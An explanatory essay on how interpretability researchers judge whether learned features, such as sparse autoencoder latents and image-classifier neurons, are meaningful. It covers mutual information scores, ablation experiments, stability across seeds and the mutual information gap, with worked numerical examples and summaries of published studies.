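# Mutual information, ablation and stability as evidence that learned features are meaningful

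## Features, and the three kinds of evidence for them

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through a series of layers. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what activations mean, often by splitting them into features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as a curved line in an image or Arabic script in a text. Automated methods now propose millions of candidate features, but nobody has an independent list of the right ones, so researchers rely on three kinds of indirect evidence. They check how much information a candidate carries about a concept they already know (mutual information and similar scores), what changes when they remove it from the network (ablation), and whether it reappears when they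 repeat the search from another random starting point (stability).

### Neurons and features

A neuron is a single unit of a network, one number in a layer's list. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the word only for layers where the architecture singles out the individual numbers, usually by applying a function to each one separately. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers read from and add to a running vector called the residual stream, whose coordinates are not singled out in this way. One could rotate the coordinates, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically but has different units, so it makes little sense to ask what a single coordinate means there.

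Features are harder to define. On the usual view, a network represents a feature as a direction in activation space (a fixed combination of neurons), and the further the activations extend along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that features in this sense are the fundamental units of neural networks, and labelled the claim speculative. Elhage and colleagues try three definitions of which input properties count as features, and are not quite happy with any. The first, any function of the input, admits "cat plus car" as readily as "cat", though it looks like a mixture of two features. The second, a concept that people understand, would exclude any chemical structure that AlphaFold (a system that predicts how proteins fold) relies on but no chemist has yet recognised. They work with the third, a property to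 which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admit that it is slightly circular.

A more recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), defines a feature as a structure in activation space whose activity predicts a concept and also has a causal effect on it. Both conditions can be tested, and most of what automated methods produce is only a candidate feature until someone has done so.

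### Why one neuron can respond to unrelated things

Neural networks would be much easier to interpret if every feature had its own neuron. Some features do, or nearly do. But Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The neuron does not seem to detect a subtle property that all three share, because images optimised to excite it contain recognisable whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like these are called polysemantic, and we cannot tell from the activation alone which kind of input made them fire.

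The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in toy networks that had to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The drawback is interference, since an active feature also produces a weak signal for its neighbours, but this matters little when features rarely occur together. If there are more features than neurons, some neurons must help represent several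 features.

Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give a small counterexample with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of text, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron fires on only one kind, the model predicts that quarter of the text perfectly and has to guess among three words for the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on two kinds, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower, even though nothing here is in superposition. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it.

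### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the features lie along directions that no single neuron matches, one has to search for the directions. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a much longer list z, in which most entries should be zero. Its decoder tries to rebuild x from that list. In the basic form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out:

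z = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D z + b_D

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The SAE learns the W's and b's, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each entry of z is a latent. Each latent has a column in W_D, its decoder direction, which the decoder multiplies by the latent's activation and adds to the reconstruction. The first term of the loss is the squared error of that reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the latents' activations multiplied by λ, so every active latent increases the loss. Training usually holds the decoder directions at a fixed length, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the second term by shrinking all its activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. Some later designs drop the second term and keep only the k largest activations.

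Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors. They and many others call these latents "features". "Latent" is the safer word because it leaves open whether a unit corresponds to anything the network represents.

That question stays open because the loss has no term for concepts or for what the network does with its activations. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited width could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per input, but it would be a lookup table from which nobody would learn anything. A more ordinary problem is absorption. Suppose one latent fires on words beginning with S and another on the word "short". If the second latent's decoder direction already includes some of the "begins with S" direction, the SAE can represent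 "short" with only the second latent active instead of both. This lowers the loss, but the first latent now has an arbitrary exception for "short".

### Why quality needs proxies

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, suppose that each activation vector is a sparse combination of unknown vectors, the true features of the network. Their goal is a set of learned directions that includes a close match for every true feature. Researchers can check for these matches in a toy network whose builder chose the features, and Bricken and colleagues say that such networks were crucial to their early progress. The true features of a real language model are unknown, so researchers have no list to compare the learned directions with.

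Good reconstruction doesn't establish that an SAE's features are meaningful, because the SAE might rebuild the activations accurately from the wrong directions. Barez and colleagues note that when the directions in a dictionary are far from perpendicular, different sparse combinations of them can add up to the same activation vector.

So researchers use proxy measures, scores that stand in for the quality they cannot observe. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single proxy. They tried an information-based score that favoured the SAE with the least total information in the autoencoder and the data together, but it did not generally agree with their own sense of which latents were interpretable. SAEs with hundreds of latents active at once could score better than sparser ones. They ended up using a mixture of manual inspection, statistics on how often latents fire, reconstruction error and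 toy models. In vision research, *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) likewise assumes that no single score can establish the quality of an SAE, because the concepts behind a real vision model's activations are unobserved. Karvonen and colleagues scored over 200 SAEs on eight measures and found that gains on the customary proxies did not reliably lead to better performance on practical tasks.

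### Four things that "a good feature" can mean

Part of the difficulty is that people can mean several things when they call a latent a good feature. They may mean that someone who reads a description of it can correctly predict when it will fire. They may mean that it tracks a concept, firing when the concept is present and not otherwise. They may mean that the network uses it, so that later computation would change without it. Or they may mean that the same method would find it again from a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training.

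A description of a latent can easily be readable without helping to predict when the latent fires. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model read passages on which a latent fires, write a description, and then use the description to predict the latent's activity on other passages. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is the latent's autointerpretability score. Among the first five latents of one SAE, the description "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, while one about the letter W scored 0.55.

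A feature may also track a property that the network does not use. An SAE learns from activations alone, and Bricken and colleagues concede that its latents could in theory reflect structure in the training data that is irrelevant to the network's function. Conversely, the unrecognised chemical structure in AlphaFold would be something the network uses but people do not understand.

Each kind of evidence bears on one of these claims. Mutual information and related measures bear on whether a latent tracks a concept, ablation on whether the model uses the latent, and stability on whether the latent is an accident of its training run. None bears directly on human understanding, which researchers assess with autointerpretability scores or human judges. Barez and colleagues propose an evaluation framework with five dimensions: attribution faithfulness (whether the importance a method assigns to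 a component matches its causal effect), completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Tracking a concept is not among the five. The survey discusses mutual information in an appendix, as a way to quantify what a representation encodes, and notes that this does not by itself establish a mechanism.

### Mutual information, with two latents

Mutual information measures how much the value of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a foregone conclusion has 0. For a latent Z and a concept C,

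I(Z;C) = H(C) − H(C|Z)

where H(C) is the uncertainty about whether the concept is present before one looks at the latent, and H(C|Z) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Suppose a concept occurs on 10% of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. Then H(C) is about 0.47 bits. Latent A fires on half of the concept's tokens and nowhere else. When it fires, on 5% of all tokens, no uncertainty remains. When it does not fire, the concept is still present on 5 of every 95 tokens, which leaves about 0.30 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.28 bits, so latent A provides about 0.47 − 0.28 = 0.19 bits of information about the concept.

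Latent B fires on 20% of tokens, which include all of the concept's tokens and an equal number of others. When it fires, the concept is present half the time, so one bit of uncertainty remains. When it is silent, the concept is always absent and no uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.20 bits, down from about 0.47, so latent B provides about 0.27 bits of information about the concept.

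| | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all tokens on which it fires | 5% | 20% |
| Share of its firings that fall on the concept | 100% | 50% |
| Share of the concept's tokens that it catches | 50% | 100% |
| Mutual information | 0.19 bits | 0.27 bits |
| F1 score | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 0.69 | 0.67 |

B scores higher even though it is less specific. When B is inactive, which is on four fifths of the text, the concept is certain to be absent, and this provides more bits than A's occasional activations, which make the concept certain to be present. But B would still score 0.27 bits if every one of its false positives were an HTTP request, and it would then be the kind of polysemantic unit that SAEs are meant to replace. Bricken and colleagues regard specificity as the more important property for ruling out polysemanticity, and A is much more specific than B.

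Other measures of association rank the pair differently. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the second and third rows of the table, is the same for both, while ordinary correlation is slightly higher for A. The better choice presumably depends on the use, with B suiting an alarm that must not miss anything and A suiting a label that needs to be trusted.

Mutual information also doesn't distinguish positive from negative association, so a latent that fired on every token except the concept's would score the full 0.47 bits. Its maximum falls as the concept gets rarer, to about 0.08 bits for a concept that occurs on 1% of tokens. Researchers also have to estimate it from finite samples of continuous activations, which introduces errors.

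All such scores share a weakness because concepts often occur together. A latent that seems to track beaks may be tracking feathers. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) first matches latents to human labels by F1, then checks whether the matched latents respond in the right direction to images that differ in exactly one concept. A latent that is matched to beaks but tracks feathers might pass the first test and should fail the second. But the second test changes only the image, not the network, so a latent could pass both tests without affecting the network's output.

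### Ablation and stability

Ablating a latent means replacing its activation with zero, an average or some other value (the choice can matter a good deal), running the rest of the network as usual, and measuring what changes. If the network then does worse at some task, it was relying on what the latent contributed.

Cunningham and colleagues ablated a latent that fires on apostrophes. This mainly lowered the model's prediction of "s" as the next token, as one would expect if the model uses the latent to complete words like "let's". But a drop in performance means little without a comparison, and Barez and colleagues recommend also removing random components of matched size. Ablation also doesn't show that a unit represents only one concept. The survey defines a polysemantic neuron as one whose activations influence behaviour connected with two distinct concepts, so such a neuron passes the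 test for use for both concepts.

Stability is the degree to which separate training runs of the same method find the same latents. To measure it, researchers train an SAE several times on the same activations with different seeds, match the latents of one run to those of another by some rule, and measure how closely the matched latents agree. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the latents stay the same from seed to seed, and that frequent and semantically clear latents tend to recur more consistently than rare ones.

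A latent that appears in only one run may be an artefact, or it may be a real but rare feature that the other runs had no spare latent to represent. If a latent reappears across runs, the seed is not responsible for it, but it may still reflect a distortion caused by the data, architecture or loss that the runs share. Absorption, for example, comes from the sparsity penalty and could well appear in every run.

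## Image-classifier neurons: does information about a class predict importance?

Well before sparse autoencoders, researchers were arguing about whether information predicts importance for single neurons in image classifiers. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that how strongly a neuron favoured one class of image hardly predicted how much worse the network became when that neuron was removed. Researchers had by then found neurons that respond to dog heads or bicycle wheels, and it had been natural to assume that neurons with such clear preferences contribute a lot to a network's performance. Over the next two years, other researchers got different answers when they looked at the damage to single classes, at one layer at a time, and at networks trained to have less selective neurons.

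### Scoring neurons, then removing them

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "bedroom" or "waterfall". Morcos and colleagues scored its neurons with a class selectivity index adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_−max is its average activation on all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on waterfalls and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. Selectivity is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that is active on only one class.

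The index is not a perfect measure of information, as Morcos and colleagues acknowledge, because a neuron with a little information about every class scores low. So they repeated their experiments with the mutual information between a neuron's activation and the class. The two scores can rank neurons in opposite orders. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and three neurons that are either on or off for every image of a class:

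| The neuron fires on | Class selectivity | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 class of 10 | 1.00 | 0.47 bits |
| 2 classes of 10 | 0.80 | 0.72 bits |
| 5 classes of 10 | 0.38 | 1.00 bit |

The neuron that fires on five of the ten classes is the least selective, but knowing whether it fires always halves the number of possible classes, which provides one bit of information. The neuron that fires on two classes has a selectivity of 0.80, even though its firing doesn't distinguish between them. With 1,000 classes, its selectivity would be 0.998, so a neuron with a high selectivity index can still be polysemantic.

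Morcos and colleagues studied a small fully connected network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). A convolutional network applies each filter at every position in the image, and the researchers treated the resulting grid of activations as a single neuron. They set the activation of one neuron at a time to zero and measured the network's loss on test images. They chose zero because replacing activations with their average harmed performance more, though they did not explain why it did.

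In the MNIST network, the Spearman correlation (a correlation of ranks, which runs from −1 to 1) between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. Many highly selective neurons made almost no difference when removed. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, removing selective neurons did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation for each layer separately and found that the negative relationship came mostly from early layers, with no relationship in later layers.

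The paper concludes that mutual information, too, was generally a poor predictor of importance. The results, in an appendix, were slightly less consistent, with some relationship between the two in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

They also suggested that highly selective neurons may harm a network, because batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales activations and tends to improve performance, lowered neurons' selectivity and raised their mutual information with the class. This is weak evidence, since batch normalisation changes much more than selectivity. They warned that studying networks through their most selective neurons may be misleading, but added that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. A neuron that detects wheels would respond to cars, bicycles and ambulances, so it could have modest class selectivity even if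 it tracked wheels very well.

### Damage to a single class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the ablations and recorded how much removing each neuron reduced accuracy on each class, as well as overall accuracy. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of scenes in 365 classes.

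One neuron in AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, removing any one neuron changed overall accuracy by less than 1 point, but removing any one of more than half of them lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points.

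The reason is simple arithmetic. When every class has the same number of test images, overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, so

overall drop = (sum of the drops in all classes) / (number of classes)

The losses on youth hostels and bedrooms together contribute (23 + 15) / 365, or about 0.1 points, which is half of the overall drop. With more classes, each one affects overall accuracy less. If a network loses 50 points on one ImageNet class and nothing on the other 999, it misclassifies 25 more of the 50,000 validation images (50 per class), and overall accuracy falls by 0.05 points. Even a class that went from perfect accuracy to zero would lower overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. Gains of one point in each of fifty other classes would cancel a 50-point loss, and Zhou and colleagues did find that some classes gained slightly when they removed a neuron.

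Zhou and colleagues compared neurons with random directions, because the worst-hit of 365 classes might often show a large drop by chance. To remove a random direction, they rotated a layer's coordinates at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero, and rotated back. Removing real neurons did more damage to the worst-hit class than removing random directions did, so neither noise nor the removal of an arbitrary direction fully explains the effect.

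They also found that the more selective a neuron was, the more its worst-hit class tended to lose. They then trained a simple classifier on neurons from three copies of AlexNet to predict which class would lose most, given a neuron's selectivity for each class. On neurons from two other copies, it picked the right class 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for a uniform guess among the 365 classes.

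Zhou and colleagues confirmed that selectivity is a poor predictor of overall damage, and wrote that the two sets of results are compatible. To that extent, the disagreement was about whether a neuron has to matter to overall accuracy, or only to accuracy on some class, to count as important. For interpretability, damage to a class seems the better measure. The claim that a neuron detects beds implies that removing it should make the network worse at recognizing bedrooms, but not that it should affect unrelated classes such as volcanoes.

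Researchers differ somewhat on how well a neuron's selectivity for a class predicts the damage to that class when the neuron is ablated. Zhou and colleagues call selectivity a good predictor. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, put the correlation at about 0.22 in absolute value, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation, and call it "significant but relatively weak". They report that some highly selective neurons were critical for a class but many were unimportant.

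Researchers can find much larger effects if they choose neurons by how much damage removing them does. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) chose the neurons in one layer whose removal most reduced the network's ability to recognise ski resorts. Removing the top four of 512 reduced accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top twenty reduced it to 53.5%, where chance is 50%. Accuracy over all classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they kept those twenty neurons and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%, while accuracy over all classes fell to 2.1%. So a network can rely mostly on a few neurons to recognise a class. But because these neurons were chosen by the effect of removing them, the experiment doesn't show whether a selectivity score would have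 found them.

### Removing neurons in order of information

In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) objected to removing neurons one at a time. If several neurons carry the same information, removing one does little harm, so important information can look unimportant. They preferred cumulative ablation, which ranks the neurons by a score and removes more and more of them in that order, starting from the bottom or the top. If the score tracks importance, removing neurons from the bottom should do less harm than removing them at random, and removing them from the top should do more.

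They trained small fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing), with 35 or 50 seeds for each setting. To estimate mutual information, they reduced each neuron's output to a single bit, which in ReLU networks records only whether the neuron is active. Dividing the outputs more finely made little difference. They also used their own selectivity score, which measures how much a neuron's outputs differ from its usual outputs on the class where that difference is largest.

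When the neurons of a whole MNIST network were ranked together by mutual information, removing the least informative neurons did more harm than removing neurons at random. The effect was mild in networks trained with a penalty on large weights and severe in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. This agreed with the findings of Morcos and colleagues. When the neurons of each layer were ranked separately, the relationship mostly reversed. Removing a layer's most informative neurons did more harm than removing random ones, and removing its least informative neurons did less.

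Both results can hold because typical values differ between layers. Take an invented network with two neurons in each of two layers:

| Neuron | Mutual information | Accuracy lost on removal |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, A | 0.1 bits | 6 points |
| First layer, B | 0.2 bits | 8 points |
| Second layer, C | 0.6 bits | 1 point |
| Second layer, D | 0.7 bits | 3 points |

Within each layer, ablating the more informative neuron does more damage, but across all four neurons the rank correlation between information and damage is −0.6, an example of Simpson's paradox.

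Amjad and colleagues found much the same pattern in their real networks. First-layer neurons detect general patterns that carry little information about the class on their own, but later layers build on these patterns, so removing the neurons harms performance. Second-layer neurons are individually informative but often redundant. In the FashionMNIST network, removing the 50 lowest-ranked of the 100 second-layer neurons had a negligible effect. They conclude that these scores should not be compared across layers.

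It is less clear that Simpson's paradox explains the original result. Morcos and colleagues also looked at each layer separately and found a negative relationship in early layers of the CIFAR-10 network and none in later ones. The two groups therefore report opposite relationships within a layer. But they studied different networks and removed neurons in different ways, so both may well be right about the networks they studied. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found that the relationship was weak in their own networks when they used it. It was also weak when they replaced ReLU with the sigmoid, a smooth function that squeezes activations into the range from 0 to 1.

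Amjad and colleagues also give two examples in which any score for single neurons fails, even within a layer. Two neurons with identical outputs receive the same high score, although the network could do without either one if the other's weights were adjusted. Conversely, suppose there are two classes, and an image belongs to the first when exactly one of two neurons is active. Each neuron alone can then provide 0 bits about the class, while the two together determine it.

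### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation removes a neuron from a trained network, in which the other neurons learned their weights while that neuron was present. A drop in accuracy therefore shows that this network depended on the neuron, but not whether it could have learned to do the same job without selective neurons. If accuracy does not drop, other neurons may carry the same information.

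Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore changed the training instead. They added a term to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × (mean class selectivity)

They averaged the selectivity index over the neurons in each layer and then over the layers, leaving out the output layer, which has to be selective. Training minimises the loss, so a negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it, and the size of α sets how strong the penalty or reward is. A penalty should lower accuracy on test images if networks need selective neurons, and raise it if selective neurons are harmful, as Morcos and colleagues had suggested in 2018. They trained 20 networks with different seeds for each setting.

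For ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet), a moderate penalty reduced mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22, and accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. A stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. Accuracy fell below that level only when selectivity dropped below about 0.10. The other networks did not benefit. In ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2%. A version of VGG16, another convolutional network, lost 0.5% accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of five. There is therefore much broader evidence that selectivity is unnecessary than that its natural level is harmful.

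Rewarding neurons for class selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. In ResNet18, accuracy fell even at the smallest reward tested, and at the largest it fell to about 25%. Making neurons more class-selective is therefore not a way to improve a network's classification.

A feature need not line up with a single neuron, so a network might avoid the penalty by spreading each class-selective direction over many neurons. Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combination of neurons with the highest class selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, which suggests that the selectivity had not merely been spread across neurons. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum was much the same whatever the penalty. Class-selective directions near the output therefore seem to survive even when individual neurons become less selective.

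*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, 2023) complicates the conclusion that networks don't need selective neurons. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training data), then fell in all but the last of the network's four main blocks. Strongly penalizing selectivity from the start of training did lasting harm to accuracy, but the same penalty from the second epoch onward had little effect. This network therefore needed class selectivity only briefly, and the selective neurons that remain in its early and middle layers may be left over from that first phase.

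Ranadive and colleagues also ran ablations on the finished network. Removing the most selective neurons did less harm than removing random neurons in the first three blocks, as Morcos and colleagues would have expected, but more harm in the last block. However, they ranked all the neurons in a block together, and each block contains several layers, so differences between layers could still distort the comparison in the way Amjad and colleagues describe.

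These results leave open whether networks need neurons that are selective for something simpler than a class. Leavitt and Morcos mention an experiment by Ukita (2018), who found that removing neurons with a strong preference for edges of a particular orientation did more harm than removing neurons with a weak preference. The rest of the network may rely on an edge detector even if the detector carries almost no information about an image's class.

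### Claims that can turn out false

In a second 2020 paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos argue that interpretability research relies too much on intuition. A picture of what excites a neuron can give people a strong feeling that they understand it, even if the neuron does nothing important. They propose stating hypotheses that an experiment could refute, and illustrate this by improving one hypothesis in stages.

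The hypothesis begins as "feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (a DNN is a deep neural network), which is too vague to test. The second version, that feature-selective neurons exist, is testable, but finding some would not show that they matter. The third version is that removing feature-selective neurons lowers test accuracy. This specifies an experiment and a result that would count against the hypothesis. Morcos and colleagues had tested a similar prediction for class-selective neurons in 2018.

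The strongest version of the hypothesis is about particular images. If single neurons that detect curves are necessary, removing them should reduce accuracy on round objects, and removing more selective neurons should reduce it more. A rival hypothesis is that the network relies more on directions spread over many neurons. In that case, removing a curve direction that aligns with no single neuron should reduce accuracy more than removing the curve neurons. Leavitt and Morcos remained sceptical about single neurons and thought that class selectivity might be misleading. But the outcome they ask for here is the loss of accuracy on specific classes, which Zhou and colleagues had measured, rather than the overall accuracy measured in the original experiment.

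Two studies show why the prediction has to be specific. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026), a study of a general-purpose audio model, switching off 26 neurons specific to classical music and jazz affected genre classification more than switching off random neurons did. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) examined image reconstruction and identified 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy form of image noise. Restoring only those neurons did not improve the reconstruction.

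## The mutual information gap: scoring latents against known factors

A neuron that carries little information about an image's class may still track something else. Disentanglement research avoids this problem by using artificial images whose relevant properties are all known. In dSprites, a standard collection, five factors determine each image: shape (3 values), size (6), rotation (40), horizontal position (32) and vertical position (32). Researchers train a network on the images without giving it the factors, then check whether each factor has its own latent. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed a score for this, the mutual information gap, in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*.

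The networks are usually variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image into a few latents and rebuild it from them. The encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each latent, and the loss includes a penalty that keeps each latent's distribution close to a fixed one. Most competing methods modify this penalty to make the latents more independent of each other. A VAE may have only ten latents, far fewer than an SAE.

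### How the gap works

For each factor, one finds the two latents that provide the most information about it, subtracts the second from the first, and divides by the factor's entropy. The gap is the average over all K factors:

gap = (1/K) Σ_k [I(Z_first; V_k) − I(Z_second; V_k)] / H(V_k)

Here V_k is a factor, and Z_first and Z_second are the two latents most informative about it. A latent can provide up to 5 bits about a position with 32 equally common values, but only about 2.6 bits about a size with six. Dividing by the factor's entropy puts the gaps for different factors on the same scale, from 0 to 1.

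Consider some ways in which latents could encode horizontal position:

| What the latents encode | Best latent | Second-best latent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent gives the exact position | 5 bits | 0 bits | 1.0 |
| Two latents each give the exact position | 5 bits | 5 bits | 0.0 |
| One latent gives the left or right half, another the position within that half | 4 bits | 1 bit | 0.6 |
| One latent gives the left or right half, and no other latent helps | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0.2 |

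In the second row, the two latents are perfect copies. Each is fully informative, so the gap is zero. The last network has lost most of the information about position, yet it scores higher than the one with two copies.

Chen and colleagues had two reasons for subtracting the second-best latent's mutual information. They argue that if one latent reliably models a factor, no other latent needs to be informative about it. They also wanted latents that mix factors to score low. Suppose two factors are fair coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1, and one latent holds their sum and another their difference. Each latent provides half a bit about each coin, so the gap is zero. The gap is also zero when two latents are perfect copies of the same factor, so the score doesn't distinguish latents with a clear meaning from mixtures.

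A high gap doesn't rule out polysemantic latents either. If one latent had a different value for each of the four combinations of the two coins, and no other latent were informative, the gap would be 1. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that the gap measures compactness (whether each factor is in a single latent), not whether each latent holds a single factor. Other scores measure the second property. Modularity compares the information one latent carries about different factors. DCI Disentanglement uses a model trained to predict the factors from the latents, and is high when each latent matters for predicting only one factor.

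### What this implies for sparse autoencoders

SAEs often split one concept over several latents, and the gap can then be low even if the latents together identify the concept perfectly. Suppose the concept from the first section, which occurs on 10% of tokens, is split between two latents. One fires on half of those tokens, the other fires on the other half, and neither fires elsewhere. Each provides 0.19 bits about the concept, so the gap is zero. If we deleted one of them, and no other latent was informative, the gap would rise to 0.19/0.47, or about 0.40, even though the SAE would represent less of the concept.

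In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested a similar arrangement. They divided each factor's range into intervals and gave each interval its own latent, so exactly one latent per factor was active at a time. Information-based scores, including the gap, fell as the number of latents per factor grew.

A low gap for an SAE could therefore mean that its latents mix concepts, that it has split a concept cleanly across several latents, or that it has barely represented the concept. Reporting the best latent's mutual information with the concept, as well as the gap, distinguishes the last case. Recognising a clean split requires measuring the information that several latents jointly carry about the concept. This is much harder to estimate, because twenty binary latents have over a million possible combinations, more than most sets of labelled examples could cover.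 Researchers often train a classifier on a few latents instead, as in sparse probing.

A more basic obstacle is that there is no complete list of factors for a language model. Researchers can calculate the gap for the concepts they have labelled, but a latent that tracks an unlabelled concept would not add to the score.

### Twelve thousand models

Even with a complete list of factors, a high score may not be due to a good method. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) trained six kinds of VAE on seven data sets. They used six penalty strengths for each kind and 50 seeds for each combination, for a total of 12,600 models. They scored the models with six measures, including the mutual information gap.

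Locatello and colleagues began by proving that no method can find the true factors from the data alone unless it makes assumptions about them. For example, two independent factors might follow the same bell curve. If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get two new variables, each a mixture of the originals, which are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A generator could produce exactly the same images from either pair, so we can't tell from the images which pair is the real one. The paper proves that such mixtures exist for any set of independent factors with a joint density. A method may still work in practice, since real data may have structure that it can exploit. An SAE's preference for sparse latents assumes that the factors are sparse, so how well it can find them depends on how well that assumption fits the data.

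Five of the six scores, all except Modularity, correlated strongly with each other on three versions of dSprites and mildly on the other data sets. The gap and DCI Disentanglement agreed especially well. However, scores that correlate strongly over thousands of models can still disagree widely about individual ones. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, a longer treatment of these experiments, compares two models that look about equally disentangled when one views the images they produce as each latent varies. The first model has the larger gap, 0.66 against 0.33, but the lower DCI Disentanglement, 0.77 against 0.94.

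Locatello and colleagues tried to predict the scores from the choices made in training. On average, the method alone explained 37% of the variance, and the method and the strength of its penalty together explained 59%. The seed accounted for the remaining 41%, slightly more than the method alone. A run with poor settings and a good seed often scored higher than a run with good settings and a bad seed. Training one model with each of two methods and comparing their gaps therefore reveals little about which method is better.

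Locatello and colleagues found no clear pattern linking the disentanglement scores to reconstruction error or several other quantities that need no labels, so these gave no clear way to pick out the lucky runs. They also tried choosing settings on one data set and applying them to another. When only the seed changed, the chosen settings did at least as well as a random model 80.7% of the time. This fell to 59.3% with a different data set, and to 54.9%, not much better than chance, when the score was different as well.

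Locatello and colleagues also did not find that more disentangled models were reliably more useful. For each model, they divided the accuracy of a classifier trained on 100 labelled examples by its accuracy when trained on 10,000. If disentanglement made learning easier, models with higher disentanglement scores should have had higher ratios, but this was not consistently the case. The researchers urge caution about this result because few of their models were well disentangled.

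### Bins and small samples

Researchers have to estimate I(Z;V), and the result depends on their method. The most common approach is to sort a latent's values into bins and count how often each bin occurs with each value of the factor. Locatello and colleagues used 20 bins and 10,000 images. Chen and colleagues instead used the probabilities from the VAE's encoder. This isn't possible with an ordinary SAE, because its encoder outputs a single number per latent.

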